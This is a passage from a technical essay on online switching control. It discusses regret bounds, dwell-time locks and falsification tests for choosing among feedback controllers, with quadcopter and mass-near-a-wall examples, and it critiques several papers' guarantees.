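Let κ = 2, ρ = 0.9 and βw = 1, and suppose a batch starts with a state of size 10. The limits for the first four steps are 19, 17.2, 15.6 and 14.1. A controller that increases the state by 10% per step produces states of size 11, 12.1, 13.3 and 14.6, so it fails by exceeding the limit at the fourth step.

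The same controller can pass if it starts close to the target. The theory requires batches of at least

ln(2√2 κ)/ln(1/ρ) = 16.4,

or 17 steps here. From a state of size 0.2, the controller reaches 1.01 after 17 steps, just under the limit of 1.07. If the algorithm picks it again immediately, it fails at the seventh step. The test therefore does not identify every bad controller at once, but a controller that passes has kept the state within the limit anyway.

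A controller with the required property never fails, so the pool never becomes empty. But if the designer chose constants that are too strict, every controller may fail. In that case, Li and colleagues suggest increasing κ and β, moving ρ closer to one, and restarting.

### The cost of trying bad controllers

Li and colleagues measure performance by *regret*: the algorithm's expected total cost minus that of the best stabilising controller, had it run from the start. For N controllers, of which M lack the required stability property, the regret over T steps is at most of order

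N^(1/3) T^(2/3) + e^(O(M)),

apart from a logarithmic factor. The first term grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Running the system a thousand times as long divides that term's share of the average by ten. This part of the proof also requires the good controllers to forget their starting state exponentially fast, but the bound on the state does not.

The second term is exponential in the number of bad controllers. Because the controllers are black boxes, the algorithm learns nothing about one by running another, so in the worst case it tries every bad controller in a row. Suppose κ = 2 and no controller can more than double the size of the state in one step. A bad controller can nearly double the state without failing the test, then double it again in the step that fails. Each bad controller can therefore make the state up to four times as large,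 and five in a row can multiply it by up to 4⁵ = 1,024.

This penalty does not depend on T, because the algorithm removes each controller only once. Li and colleagues did not prove that every algorithm must incur it. They suggest that knowing the structure of the controllers might reduce it. The motor example supports this, because with two models, running one controller was enough to judge both.

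The algorithm was tested on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a target in a vertical plane. The library had 81 controllers with different gains and estimates of the quadcopter's mass, inertia and arm length. The mass estimates were deliberately inaccurate. Over 100 trials, Exp3 with batches had much higher regret than Exp3-ISS, and its trajectories had large spikes.

The falsification method did better than Exp3-ISS at first, because it stopped exploring as soon as it found a stabilising controller. But it had picked that controller more or less at random, so its average regret grew in proportion to time. Exp3-ISS strayed further from the target than the falsification method early on, but later came closer to it.

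The theorem assumes that a good controller works from every state, but a real quadcopter's controllers do not. Li and colleagues argue that stability near the target is enough in practice, since their algorithm keeps the state in a fairly small region. I find this convincing only when there are few bad controllers, because several in a row could carry the quadcopter to a state that no controller in the library can recover from.

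### When the plant is known but the costs are not

An engineer who knows the plant can remove the destabilising controllers beforehand. Switching among the rest can still make the state grow, and the engineer may not know which controller will have the lowest cost. For example, the cost of running an industrial plant may depend on an electricity price known only afterwards. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (Nakamura, Ito and Ishii, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case, which requires every controller to satisfy the stability inequality above with known constants.

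After each step, the algorithm subtracts the model's prediction from the actual next state to find the effect of the disturbance. If the model predicted a state of 1.0 and the sensor shows 1.2, the disturbance added 0.2. The algorithm then replays the disturbance in a separate simulation of each controller. Once the cost function is known, the algorithm can calculate the cost each controller would have incurred so far, including controllers it has never used.

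It converts these costs into probabilities with a method called Hedge, which makes each controller's probability proportional to e^(−η × total cost). With η = 0.1, two controllers with total costs of 20 and 30 have probabilities of 73% and 27%.

Drawing a controller independently at every step would cause frequent switching. If the probability of the first of two controllers falls from 73% to 70%, two independent draws differ 41% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues instead use *lazy sampling*. If the first controller is in use, the algorithm keeps it with probability 0.70/0.73. If the second is in use, the algorithm always keeps it, because its probability has risen. This reduces the chance of a switch to 3% while still selecting each controller with exactly its Hedge probability.

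Lazy sampling makes switches rarer but does not prevent several in quick succession. The final component, a dwell-time filter, is the lock described earlier, set to τ steps. The dwell time must satisfy

τ > ln κ / ln(1/ρ).

With κ = 2 and ρ = 0.9 this is 6.6, so seven steps are enough. The state then satisfies, at every step,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κ‖x(0)‖ + (κ/(1 − κρ^τ) + 1) βW,

where W is the largest possible disturbance. With τ = 7, κρ^τ is 0.957, so the term in brackets is 2/0.043 + 1, or about 47. With τ = 14, κρ^τ is 0.458 and the term in brackets falls to about 4.7.

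Suppose βW is 0.1 metres and the mass starts at rest at the mark. The guaranteed limit is 4.7 metres with the seven-step lock and 0.47 metres with the 14-step lock, so only the longer lock guarantees that the mass misses a wall half a metre away. As with the earlier lock, the limit holds whichever controllers the algorithm selects, so Hedge and lazy sampling affect only the cost.

The regret is at most of order √(T log N). Over a million steps, √T is 1,000, while the T^(2/3) in Li and colleagues' bound is 10,000. The improvement comes from knowing the cost that every controller would have incurred. Nakamura and colleagues note that without this information, switching costs make T^(2/3) the best possible rate. Their bound also assumes that the disturbances and costs do not react to the algorithm's choices.

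A longer lock raises the bound by keeping the system on a controller after Hedge has shifted weight away from it, but it also makes the state smaller, so each switch adds less to the bound.

### Tests with and without the lock

Nakamura and colleagues simulated a plant with two state variables and four controllers. Each is stable alone, but alternating between the first two at every step makes the state grow by about 18% every two steps. With their constants, κ = 5.2 and ρ = 0.78, the shortest permitted lock is seven steps.

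In 500 trials with randomly changing costs, the algorithm had much lower regret than a bandit method that sees only the cost of the controller in use, even though that method was tuned over 80 combinations of settings. Versions without lazy sampling or without the lock did about as well as the full algorithm, so this experiment shows the value of the extra information but not of lazy sampling or the lock.

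In another experiment, Nakamura and colleagues constructed costs that made Hedge alternately favour the two incompatible controllers. Over 300 trials, the version without the lock had much larger states and much higher regret. The lock therefore matters when the costs happen to encourage switching between incompatible controllers, which an engineer may not be able to rule out.

The guaranteed limit is very loose in this example. Although no disturbance exceeds 0.2, the formula gives a limit of about 289 for a state that starts at zero. This limit proves that the state cannot grow without bound, but it would not help much someone who needs to keep the state below ten.

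### Linear modes with unknown dynamics

Other algorithms learn how the plant behaves and redesign the controllers while the system runs. *Learn and Control while Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan and Langbort, 2022) studies a linear plant that switches between different sets of motors, perhaps because one has failed. The algorithm starts without a model of the plant or of what each motor does, but it is given the cost function, limits on the size of the unknown quantities, and one controller that stabilises the plant.

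The learner first runs that controller with added noise until its estimates are accurate enough. It then keeps a region of parameter values that contains the true ones with high probability, and designs each new controller for an optimistic choice of values from that region. When the set of motors changes, the learner reuses what it has learned about the motors still in use.

In their main setting, an outside schedule determines the switches, and the theorem requires them to be far enough apart. The dwell time is

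(ln κ − ln(1 − χ)) / (−ln(1 − γ)),

rounded up, where γ is the guaranteed decay per step and χ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. This ensures that the influence of the starting state shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − χ during each hold. The theorem as printed claims that it shrinks that much at every step, which does not follow. The part of the bound due to noise also grows slowly with time, because the noise has no upper limit.

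The regret is of order √T for each switch, up to logarithmic factors. In a simulation with three motors, the learner switched from all three to two and back. It did better than a learner that restarted at each switch, and most of the advantage came after the first switch. Both learners began with estimates within 0.0001 of the true values, so the experiment tests how well knowledge carries over more than how well the method learns an unfamiliar plant. This plant would be hard to learn from scratch because its state grows about tenfold per step without control.

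In *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching*, Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort (2026) also let the learner decide when to switch. Someone else picks the next mode and announces it just after each switch. In their motivating example, a doctor picks the next treatment, while the algorithm sets the dose and decides when it is safe to change. The learner knows the costs, has a stabilising fallback controller for every mode, and starts with an estimate close to each mode's true parameters.

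It uses a learned controller only in modes where it has enough data, and the fallback elsewhere. It also works out a dwell time from its current estimates for the present mode and the next one. With high probability, the expected squared size of the state at each switch is then at most

ᾱ × (its value at the previous switch) + β̃σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the designer picks ᾱ between 0 and 1. With ᾱ = 0.5 and β̃ = 64, the long-run limit is 128σ². This limits the average at the moments of switching, so the state may be larger in between or in an unlucky run.

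The regret bound compares the learner with a strategy that knows every mode's parameters and uses a similar dwell-time rule. For a fixed number of modes, the bound grows as n_s^(3/4) + n_m, up to logarithmic factors, where n_s is the number of switches and n_m is the number of "malignant" switches. A switch is malignant if the new mode's optimal cost is higher than the old one's from some states.

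Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues describe their regret bound as sublinear in the total number of switches, but n_m usually grows with that total. If the system alternates between two modes with different optimal costs, at least every other switch is malignant, because the optimal cost cannot fall in both directions. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of switches, and the average regret per switch need not shrink. The paper's main text includes no experiments.

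### A bounded state can still hit the wall

These guarantees are weaker than those for a certified library, which keeps the state inside a chosen set from the first step. Li and colleagues bound the sum of the state's size over time, so the state can make a large excursion early on and still have a good long-run average. Nakamura and colleagues' bound holds at every step, but it depends on the controllers' constants and may allow states far outside the safe set.

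A falsification test can also reject a destabilising controller too late. Suppose the mass is at rest at x = −0.4, the wall is at −0.5, and there are no disturbances. The supervisor has a normal and a reversed controller, and picks the wrong one. Every tenth of a second, it checks the stability inequality with κ = 2 and ρ = 0.95. The correct controller satisfies this inequality from every state. After half a second, the size of the state is 0.59 and the limit is 0.62, so the wrong controller passes. The mass hits the wall 0.07 seconds later, before the next check.

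A stricter test doesn't solve the problem. The smallest κ that the correct controller satisfies with this ρ is 1.61. With that value, the supervisor removes the wrong controller after half a second, when the mass is at −0.47 and moving towards the wall at 0.36 metres per second. The correct controller takes over but cannot stop the mass in time. To be safe, the test would have to remove a controller while another could still recover, as the monitor in the Simplex architecture does.

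From some states, no algorithm can guarantee safety without information about which way the motor pushes. Suppose the mass is at −0.4 and moving towards the wall at 0.85 metres per second. Full force away from the wall stops it with one centimetre to spare, but full force towards the wall makes it hit within a tenth of a second, before the next measurement. A command that pushes the mass away from the wall with one motor pushes it towards the wall with the other, so no first command is safe for both.

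The engineer can avoid this by first testing the motor in a safe place. With the mass at rest at the mark, a push of one newton for a tenth of a second moves it five millimetres and shows which controller to use.
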